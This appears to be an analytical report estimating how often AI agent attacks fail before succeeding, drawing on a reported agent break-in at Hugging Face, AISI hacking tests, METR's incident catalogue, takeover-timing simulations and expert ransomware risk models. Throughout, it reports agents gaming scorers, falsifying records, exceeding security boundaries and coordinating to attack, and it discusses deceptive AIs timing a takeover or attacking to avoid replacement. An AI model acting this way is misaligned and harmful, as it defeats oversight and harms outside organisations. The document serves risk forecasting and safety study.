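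The rates also changed with the task. In simulated programming jobs that an agent could not finish without crossing a security boundary, Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the attack that OpenAI had disclosed, none of the eight models attacked. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. A change in training can therefore raise a rate from near zero to a high level, so it is risky to apply one model's rate to its successor.

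### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that OpenAI disclosed was far larger. Its victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reconstructs the attack.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6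 Sol.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected a scorer to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. A human attacker who knew how the scoring worked and weighed the effort against the gain would have had no reason to attack.

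One agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the morning of 10 July. Other agents then tried to open new accounts, apparently without success, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots. Early on 11 July, the first agent discovered how to read files on a Hugging Face server. By about 16:00, roughly 30 hours after the passwords were found, another agent was running its own code there. By early on 12 July, the agents had reached private databases. Many of them stopped at about 01:30 that day, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

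The failed attempts on 10 July gave Hugging Face about a day's warning at most. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in its internal software library. A security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the library, which erased the messages that agents had left there. It approved restarting its experiments on 7 July, but four days later the agents carried out a worse attack, breaking into Hugging Face.

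An investigator on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last. A warning shot is a visible failed or limited attack that alerts people before a worse one. Whether it helps prevent the worse attack depends on how much people change in response.

For the inquiry, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The seven questions they agreed on did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither.

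The evidence was also hard to check. The investigators could not run the unreleased model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

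The investigators matched a sample of messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Many transcripts have gaps, so they record only a little over 90% of what agents did there. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore fairly reliable for that board in that week, but they are not a count of all the OpenAI agents that misbehaved in 2026.

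### One attempt or 700?

The attack on Hugging Face can have a success rate of 100% or well below 1%, depending on how one counts:

| One attempt is | A success is | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole attack | access to Hugging Face's systems | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| an agent that joined | a major new way in, found by that agent | about 700 | 2 | 0.3% |
| an agent that joined | taking part in an attack that got in | about 700 | about 700 | 100% |
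| the whole attack | a way to fool the scorer | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The two successes in the second row are the discovery of how to read files and the first use of the agents' own code on a server. Other agents made smaller discoveries, so the 0.3% figure is only illustrative.

The attack should count as one attempt when estimating how many failures come before a success. The 700 agents shared passwords, methods and instructions, and most of them could get in only because one agent had posted what it found. Counting 700 separate successes would make it look as if agents almost always succeed. If 698 of the agents were instead counted as failures, that would suggest Hugging Face had hundreds of warnings, when many of those agents were working on a break-in that had already begun.

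The number of agents does matter for a different estimate, the chance that an agent joins an attack. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined (700 of 1,200), as did over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. The share of all the agents that OpenAI launched was far lower, about 3.5% if there were 20,000. The agents influenced one another, so in the next group almost all of them might join, or none.

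If the attack is counted once, forecasters have only five successful break-ins from which to estimate severity, including Anthropic's four incidents. None came close to a billion dollars in known damage or to mass casualties. Five independent successes without a catastrophe can't on their own rule out a catastrophe rate as high as 45%, since the chance of seeing no catastrophes at that rate would be about 5% (0.55^5). This evidence still doesn't justify believing the rate is that high.

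### A test that included failed attacks

Tests by AISI, the British institute, come closer to a complete count. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could have reached outsiders in every run. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

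Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

AISI's figure of 21% is well below the 82% in Anthropic's simulation, where the task had no permitted solution and an automated tester was pushing the model to misbehave. AISI's task had an intended solution, although faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to think it had none. The 21% is therefore probably a better guide to what this model would do in a difficult hacking test with an open connection, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in office work.

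The most serious attempts failed. In one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that some actions had a limited effect, but it found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

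If success means real-world harm, the agents succeeded in none of ten runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 26%. They weren't independent, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. If the whole episode counts as one attempt, the upper bound rises to 95%, and the result barely constrains the success rate. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

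### Catalogues and company surveys

Collections of incidents cover more situations than these hacking tests, but they don't record the total number of agent runs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR began the collection for a risk assessment in February and March 2026 and added cases as it found them.

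Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It thinks there were probably more attempts that failed. Another 24 cases come from public documents, which an AI agent searched for incidents with enough detail. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

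Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more about its failures will contribute more cases, so we can't infer from these counts that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. METR warns that developers may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

The catalogue is more useful for showing what kinds of misbehaviour occur. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR judged that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44. But the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody caught, so it can't show what share of all misbehaviour monitoring would find.

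Surveys that ask companies whether an AI agent has caused an incident count companies rather than attempts, so the result depends heavily on how much each company uses agents. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes an incident that the company notices. A company with 1,000 runs a year has a 10% chance of at least one, while a company with 100,000 runs is almost certain to have one. In a survey with equal numbers of both, about 55% of companies would report an incident. If the smaller users increased to 10,000 runs each, the figure would rise to 82%, even though the agents were no more dangerous.

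Companies can report only the incidents they have noticed. Anthropic took at least six months to discover what Claude Opus 4.6 had done in January, even though the company kept its transcripts, employed specialists in AI misbehaviour and had already searched 141,006 runs.

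## Models of an attacker that can wait, copy itself and act in parallel

Most of the attackers described so far acted soon after they found an opening, and few could make many attempts at once. A future AI agent might hide its intentions for years, run as thousands of copies, or try hundreds of times before anyone reacts. Forecasters can learn little about such an attacker from past cases, so they have to rely on simple models. In one of them, the first attack comes years too early and gives people a warning. That result depends on the attackers making independent mistakes, but copies of one AI model would probably make the same ones.

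### The most overconfident attacker strikes first

titotal simulated a world in which 1,000 hostile AIs are all secretly preparing to seize power. The simulation has four steps:

1. An AI needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, for example 80%.
2. No AI knows this number. Each makes its own guess, and the guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds of them fall between eight and twelve years.
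3. Each AI attacks once it has prepared for as long as it guessed.
4. The AI with the lowest guess therefore attacks first.

The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and it never came close to ten. The guesses were right on average, but the date of the first attack depended only on the lowest one. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

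More attackers make an early first attack much more likely. Half of the guesses are above ten years, so the chance that all n AIs wait that long is 0.5^n. With ten AIs, that chance is about one in 1,000, and titotal found that the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years. With three AIs, titotal saw a decent chance of a well-prepared first attack and an equal chance of one at least four years early, but the exact chances for those settings are 12.5% and about 7%, respectively.

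The simulation estimates when attacks would happen, but not whether they would succeed. The chance of success after 3.8 years depends on how that chance grows with preparation. If it rises steadily from zero to 80% over ten years, an attack at 3.8 years would succeed 30% of the time. If it grows with the cube of the time instead, because most of the benefit of preparation comes near the end, the attack would succeed 4% of the time.

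In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. From the first AI to the last, the preparation needed falls from ten years to one and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses falls from three years to one, so the AIs with the worst judgement also start first. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

titotal did find a case in which the first attack was well prepared. Here the releases were spread over 50 years, the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation fell from ten years to 0.1. An AI released at the start that guessed 30 years too low would attack in year 70. One released in year 50 would need only a year and attack in year 51, before the overconfident one. When titotal cut the starting requirement to 70 years, the same error of 30 years led to an attack in year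 40, and the first attack was premature again.

### An AI that knows when to wait

The AIs in this simulation judge their own chances of success poorly. Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, expects advanced AIs to be more alike and better at waiting for an opportunity. He thinks a warning is unlikely if the first advanced AI is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well only until it can safely stop. Similar AIs could coordinate, wait for the best moment and all turn against people at the same time, leaving no chance to recover.

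A commenter who defended this view separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would work. All three could improve gradually. If an AI can deceive people and knows whether a takeover would work before it is able to carry one out, it will hold back until it is likely to win, and the first attempt will probably succeed. The commenter compared this to a mutiny, in which the sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

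A critic in the same discussion accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but still expected warnings from smaller offences, because people who deceive others don't wait until they can take over the world. The critic put numbers on this, assuming that AI improves without sudden jumps and that developers haven't solved the problem by the time AIs can do each kind of damage:

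| Kind of warning | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| minor damage, such as lying to a user about a scheduling tool | 95% |
| harm comparable to a crime, such as embezzling a company's money | 90% |
| major harm, such as blowing up a building | 60% |
| a failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

These estimates date from the time of GPT-3, and the break-ins of 2026 fit the second row. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack on Hugging Face the first known case in which AIs outside their company's control did something that would be a serious felony for a person. Such cases show that some AIs act early, but they don't rule out that others are waiting, because an AI that waits successfully causes no incident to record.

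Even an AI with perfect judgement might attack early if it expects its developer to replace it. Suppose its chance of winning grows by eight percentage points a year, up to 80% after ten years, and that it has a 30% chance each year of being replaced. The chance that it survives t years and then wins is:

0.7^t × 0.08t (for t up to ten years)

This is highest at about 2.8 years, so the AI's best choice is to attack then, even though the attack would succeed only 22% of the time. If the yearly risk of replacement were 5%, its best choice would be to wait the full ten years, and its attack would succeed 80% of the time.

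Hubinger's answer to the first case is that a deceptive AI loses little by being replaced if the next model will probably have similar goals, so it has no reason to hurry. The critic asked why two misaligned models should share goals, since even identical people with identical wishes can conflict when each wants something for itself. In this example, the first attack's success rate could therefore be 22% or 80%, depending on whether the AI regards its successor as a rival.

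titotal accepts that some AIs might wait until they are 99.999% sure of winning, but doubts that all of them would. An AI that placed an enormous value on victory might attack even with a one-in-a-million chance. titotal also concedes that the argument fails if AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker version attacks.

### Whether people would act on a failure

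*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It reasons that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people stop it, so any visible disaster would come from a much weaker AI. titotal also expects early failures to come from weak AIs, so they mainly disagree about what people would do next.

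titotal points to strong reactions in the past. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power. If Anyone Builds It replies with COVID-19. Many experts thought that a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely as before. After a weak AI caused a disaster, developers might also argue that the remedy was a more intelligent AI.

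Engineers learn more from a failure if they understand what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to a particular part of a model, and *If Anyone Builds It* says they usually retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Retraining may also make later warnings less likely if it removes careless attempts and leaves patient ones.

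*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for an event to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody has to have a suitable policy ready. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all eight would hold 17% of the time (0.8^8). If nine failures each had an independent 17% chance of prompting action, the chance that at least one would prompt it is about 81%.

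The failures would probably not be independent in this sense, because people get used to repeated events. The reaction to an attack also depends on more than its severity. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and the White House got involved after queues formed at petrol stations.

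The response to the Hugging Face attack fell between what the two sides expected. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, while more than 100 companies signed a non-binding pledge on cyber defence.

### A failure staged to mislead

An AI might also fail on purpose. For example, a model could attack only when its instructions lack a certain sentence, which might lead its developer to conclude that the sentence prevents attacks and rely on it for a more powerful model. An AI that has already copied itself to hidden servers could stage a clumsy attack so that governments halt rival projects, giving it more time to prepare.

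If an AI failed deliberately, the attempt would be recorded as a failure even though it achieved the AI's goal. Even a long run of such failures would provide no information about what the AI could do, as when a model fails tests on purpose.

Staging is risky for the AI, however. People might respond to any attack by shutting the model down, so the AI has to predict their reaction correctly. An AI that can misjudge its own preparation by six years might easily misjudge their reaction too. Staged failures are therefore more plausible for a very capable AI than for the kind that attacks first in titotal's simulation.

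The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes how some of the agents that she and her fellow investigators studied pretended to run one command while running another. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is much less than staging an entire attack to influence people's decisions.

### A hundred copies, one plan

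Copying changes the number of attempts rather than their timing. Suppose 100 copies of a model each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if the attempts are independent, 1% if they all succeed or fail together, and somewhere in between, such as 20%, if their results are partly linked.

If copies of an AI make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the attempts all succeed or all fail together, the chance is still 1%.

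A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It first draws one success rate for the whole group and then lets every copy try independently at that rate. The rates come from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b:

average success rate = a ÷ (a + b) = 0.01

correlation between any two attempts = 1 ÷ (a + b + 1) = 0.1

The second equation gives a + b = 9, and the first then gives a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. With these values, about two thirds of groups have a rate below 0.1%, and about one in 40 has a rate above 10%.

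Every failure is evidence that the group has a low rate. After k failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

a ÷ (a + b + k) = 0.09 ÷ (9 + k)

If all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of success is 1% for the first attempt, 0.9% for the second and 0.08% for the hundredth. The 100 chances of failure multiply to about 0.80 (0.99 × 0.991 × … × 0.9992), so the chance of at least one success is about 20%. About 23 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would give the same result as these 100 linked attempts.

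| How the 100 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| correlation of 0.1 | 20% | 4.9 |
| stand or fall together | 1% | 100 |

All three rows average one success per 100 attempts. Correlation makes it less likely that any attempt succeeds, but when one does, others are more likely to succeed too. This could raise the risk of catastrophe. If an attacker had to disable at least 50 of 100 hospitals at the same time, with a 1% chance of success at each, independent attempts would practically never achieve it, while attempts that all succeed or all fail together would achieve it 1% of the time.

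The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the tests described earlier give conflicting evidence about how strongly the results of different copies are correlated. On the British institute's Zero Energy network, one model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and an older model never succeeded, so knowing the model was enough to predict the result. On the institute's older network, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, so identical copies with the same task can get different results.

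Copies differ partly because a language model's choice of words is partly random, so two runs can take different paths. They may also divide up the work, which makes their attempts less alike. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated and pursued separate lines of work, but also came into conflict and duplicated each other's efforts. When copies duplicate each other's efforts, many of their attempts add nothing.

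### Copies that misjudge the same way

titotal's 1,000 AIs make 1,000 independent guesses, which guarantees that one of them will be far too optimistic. Copies of one model share its training and therefore many of its misjudgements. To see the effect, split each AI's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and keep the total standard deviation at two years. The correlation is then the shared part's portion of the total variance (the standard deviation squared).

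If the AIs' attack times have a correlation of 0.9, the part that varies independently for each AI has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or 0.63 years. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the first attack comes on average at 10 − 3.24 × 0.63, or about eight years.

| Correlation between the guesses | Average time of the first attack | Chance that it comes after ten years or more |
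|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 copies behave much like three or four independent AIs. With three, the first attack would come after 8.3 years on average, and with four, after 7.9. This weakens titotal's result considerably, because a first attack after eight years is much more likely to succeed than one after 3.5. In the example where the chance of winning rises steadily to 80%, it is 28% after 3.5 years and 64% after eight.

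Even if all 1,000 copies made exactly the same guess, it would be too low half the time, so premature attacks would still happen. But the copies would all attack together, instead of the copy with the lowest guess attacking alone. People would see one large failure or one large success, instead of a series of small failures.

Hubinger expects future AIs to be very alike, because training an advanced model costs far more than running copies of it. He predicts that most organisations will use an existing model, and that those that build their own will imitate a method that has already worked. A critic agreed that the underlying methods would be similar, but pointed out that developers train models further for different tasks, which could give them different goals. Hubinger thinks this further training mostly determines which task a general model does and leaves its goals unchanged.

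titotal expects thousands of AIs that differ widely and counts each version of a model as a separate attacker. The right number for the simulation is probably closer to the number of distinct models than to the number of running copies. If five companies each had two leading models, that would be ten, for which titotal found a first attack after about 7.5 years. Models from different companies may share misjudgements too, since they learn from much of the same text, so even ten could be too many.

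### Many attempts before anyone responds

Speed lets an attacker fit more attempts into the time that defenders take to react:

attempts before the response = number of copies × response time ÷ time per attempt

Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and that defenders do nothing until the response time has passed and then shut out every copy. The 14 days in the table are Mandiant's median time to discover an intruder. The last column uses the same beta-binomial model as before.

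| Attacker | Response time | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | With a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one person, one attempt a week | 14 days | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| one agent, two hours per attempt | 14 days | 168 | 82% | 24% |
| ten such agents | 14 days | 1,680 | nearly 100% | 38% |
| ten such agents | 1 day | 120 | 70% | 22% |
| ten such agents | 2 hours | 10 | 10% | 7% |

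The success rate per attempt is the same in every row, but the rate per campaign, meaning everything an attacker does before the response, rises from 2% to nearly 100%. The gain is smaller when attempts are correlated. Going from one agent to ten then raises the chance of success only from 24% to 38%, because if the first 168 attempts have failed, the next 1,512 will probably fail too.

Speed also makes failures less useful as warnings. The average of 99 failures before a first success would take a person who tries once a week almost two years, one agent about eight days, and ten agents about 20 hours. If defenders need 14 days to react, the agents would on average fail 99 times and then succeed before anyone had acted on the first failure.

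The Hugging Face attack involved a gap of this kind. 80,000 Hours reports that the agents had a shared way of cheating within four hours of starting to communicate on 7 July, and that OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July. The agents could have repeated those four hours of work about 70 times before the alarm.

### Attackers that learn from failures

All these calculations keep the attacker's ability fixed. An attacker that learns from its failures has a success rate that rises from one attempt to the next. Suppose it starts at 1% and gains one percentage point after each failure, so the second attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the third 3%. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is:

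0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × … × (1 − n/100)

The chance that every attempt so far has failed falls below one half at the twelfth attempt, compared with the sixty-ninth if the success rate stays at 1%. The average number of failures before the first success drops from 99 to about 11. At two hours per attempt, a single agent would need about a day.

Agents can share what they learn with other copies, and can give up their own chance of success to help the others learn. Cotra describes agents in the Hugging Face attack that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, so that the group could find out what worked. Some of those runs did end early. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, called this communication and selflessness the scariest part of the incident in *Import AI 471*, and wrote that it had greatly increased his worry about people losing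 a conflict with machines. Human thieves have little reason to get caught to help a stranger succeed, so human base rates include hardly any learning of this sort.

Learning requires feedback, though. An attacker may not find out why a filter blocked its email, and it learns from a rejected password only that one guess was wrong. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. If they fixed enough after each one to halve the attacker's chance of success, an attacker that started at 1% would have only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, however often it tried. But they would have to notice each failure and respond before the next attempt. If a team takes 14 days to respond, an agent that needs two hours per attempt has 168 failures to learn from before the team makes one improvement.

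A run of failures lowers the estimated chance of success if attempts are correlated, but raises it if the attacker learns from each one. After ten failures in a row, the next attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding in the beta-binomial model and an 11% chance if the attacker gains a percentage point each time. A forecaster can tell the two cases apart only by examining how the attempts failed. If each attempt got a little further than the last, that suggests the attacker is learning and getting closer to success, whereas ten identical failures suggest it is stuck.

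## Expert estimates that adjust base rates for AI

Forecasters can start from the human success rate and ask experts how much AI would change it, rather than wait for records of AI attacks to build up. Researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, did this in December 2025 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one kind of ransomware attack, their figures imply a success rate of about 6% without AI and 11% with the AI of late 2025. Each rate is the product of nine uncertain numbers, and an error of five percentage points in each would change the result about as much as AI does.

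### Four factors and nine scenarios

The researchers calculate risk as expected damage:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

They apply this formula to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. An amateur uses fraudulent emails to redirect an invoice payment. Small groups use bought passwords to steal data, or steal passwords to sell. Professional gangs flood a bank's website with traffic, or use ransomware against a small company or a large one. State hackers sabotage a small or a large electricity company, or steal designs from a weapons maker. The attack on the large electricity company cuts power to about a million customers.

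To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split each attack into steps from the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. They kept only the steps where failure would stop the whole attack. Each step's probability is conditional on the attacker having passed the step before, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works.

The baseline describes attackers who get no real help from AI. The researchers drew on police reports, surveys and security companies' data, and an outside expert reviewed each scenario. They acknowledge that data on failed attacks are scarce, because attackers reveal little and mostly talk about their successes.

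### Nine experts and one model playing five more

To adjust the baseline for AI, the researchers had to link a model's test scores to what an attacker could do with the model. They used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They typically asked how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step using a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

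The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method in full, use this four-part format to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and made all their estimates again.

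With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. According to SaferAI's blog post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, so the panel covered only ransomware against a small company.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They also tried this on the scenario the human panel had covered. There, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one model playing five parts gives less varied answers than nine people.

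A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

### Ransomware against a small company

In the scenario the researchers publish in full, a gang of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. It copies the company's data, locks the originals, and demands money to unlock them and keep the copies private. An attempt begins when the gang tries to break into a system that its scans have shown to be vulnerable. The gang scans systems and collects tools before that point, and both steps have a 100% chance of success in the model because the victim can't prevent them.

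| Step | Main evidence for the baseline | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into an exposed system | judgement; attackers choose flaws that are reliable to exploit | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run their own code | about half of companies have advanced detection software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 34% of medium-sized companies require a second login check | 70% | 76% | 82% |
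| Explore the network | judgement; exploring uses normal system features | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Spread to other machines | 34% of British businesses keep an offline backup | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collect data | 17% of small businesses encrypt their data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Control the attack remotely | judgement; small companies rarely restrict outgoing traffic | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Send the data out | judgement; few small companies would detect it | 85% | 91% | 91% |
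| Lock the data | 58% of backups fail during recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine steps | product | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Victim pays | industry data on ransom negotiations | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| All nine steps and payment | product | 1.9% | 3.7% | 4.2% |

If success means stealing and locking the data, the gang fails about 15 times per success without AI and eight times with the AI of late 2025. If success means getting paid, it fails about 51 times without AI and 26 times with it.

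Only the payment rate directly measures the event in question. The other baseline figures are judgements, most of them informed by statistics about defences. For example, we may know that half of companies have detection software, but not how often it stops an intruder.

The AI figures come from the simulated experts, not the human panel. The researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, so the small changes in the success rates for exploring, collecting, controlling and sending probably come from fitting curves to the estimates. Without those changes, the overall success rate with late-2025 AI would be about 10%. The fall in the success rate for running code, from 61% to 60%, also makes no sense, because the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

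The products in the table come from multiplying each step's most likely value, a shortcut the researchers themselves call statistically unsound. Their simulation gives a 90% range of 0.4% to 15% for the success rate of late-2025 AI, or between six and about 230 failures per success. The most likely value is 1.6%. The most likely value of a skewed distribution can be far below its average, so this result doesn't mean AI lowered the success rate from 6.4%.

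### Checking the baseline against LockBit

The record of LockBit, a ransomware gang whose partners carry out the attacks, provides a rough check on the researchers' 6.4% success rate. About 190 partners had more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly 3.3 each per year. The researchers estimate, from working hours alone, that a gang of ten could make about 150 attempts a year. If each partner was a gang of that size, the success rate was about 2%. If each was one person, ten partners had about 33 victims a year, and the rate was about 22%. The researchers treat partners as individuals in one part of their calculation and as gangs in another. Their figure falls between the two rates, but this doesn't confirm it.

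The researchers settled on 200 attempts a year per gang, partly by assuming a success rate of about 10%, so the two figures can't confirm each other. With ten such gangs and about $0.8 million of harm per success, the damage comes to:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Here too, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. One source the researchers consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or some 160,000 for each of about 3,000 criminals. If each criminal succeeded three or four times a year, the success rate would be about 0.002%. The rate is this low because the count probably includes every scan or email.

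### What the nine models found

Total risk rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions, where it fell, were ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. In the simulated experts' reasoning, current AI tools might mislead or slow skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages, so the fall in risk may come partly from the method.

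The success rate also rose in seven scenarios, but not the same seven. It did not rise for espionage or for data theft with bought passwords. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the harm per success, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of attackers or dollars has no upper limit. A forecaster who wants only the ratio of failures to successes can therefore avoid the most disputed numbers.

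The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which steps AI helps with most. For the small-company scenario, the simulation's 90% range for yearly damage with late-2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

### How errors multiply

When every step has to succeed, small changes in the chance of success at each step have a large effect on the overall rate. Raising that chance from 80% to 90% at each of ten steps raises the overall success rate from 11% to 35%. In the ransomware example, AI adds at most 11 percentage points to any step, but the overall rate rises by about 70%.

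Errors in the baseline figures also compound. If all nine figures were five percentage points too low, the true success rate would be 11.7% instead of 6.4%, and if all were five points too high, it would be 3.3%. The researchers' own ranges are much wider, such as 20% to 90% for running code. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but an analyst who overrates small companies' defences will probably do so at every step.

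The model also uses a single overall probability of success for each step. If an agent could try each step twice, independently, its chance of running code would rise from 50% to 75%, and its chance of completing all nine steps from 6.4% to 45%. The gain would be smaller if both tries tended to fail for the same reason. Experts may already allow for some retries in their estimates, but probably not for the hundreds that a fast agent could make.

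Counting complete attacks avoids multiplying success rates for each step. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step test in six of ten attempts. The earlier version finished it in three. If all the steps were equally hard, the newer version would need a success rate of 98.4% per step and the earlier one 96.3%. No expert could reliably tell those two rates apart, even though one gives twice as many complete attacks as the other.

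### Test scores since 2025

The researchers matched late-2025 AI to a Cybench score of 55% and a BountyBench score of 12.5%, and suspected that the BountyBench figure was already out of date. By April 2026, Cybench could no longer measure progress. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 both solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs, on every attempt.

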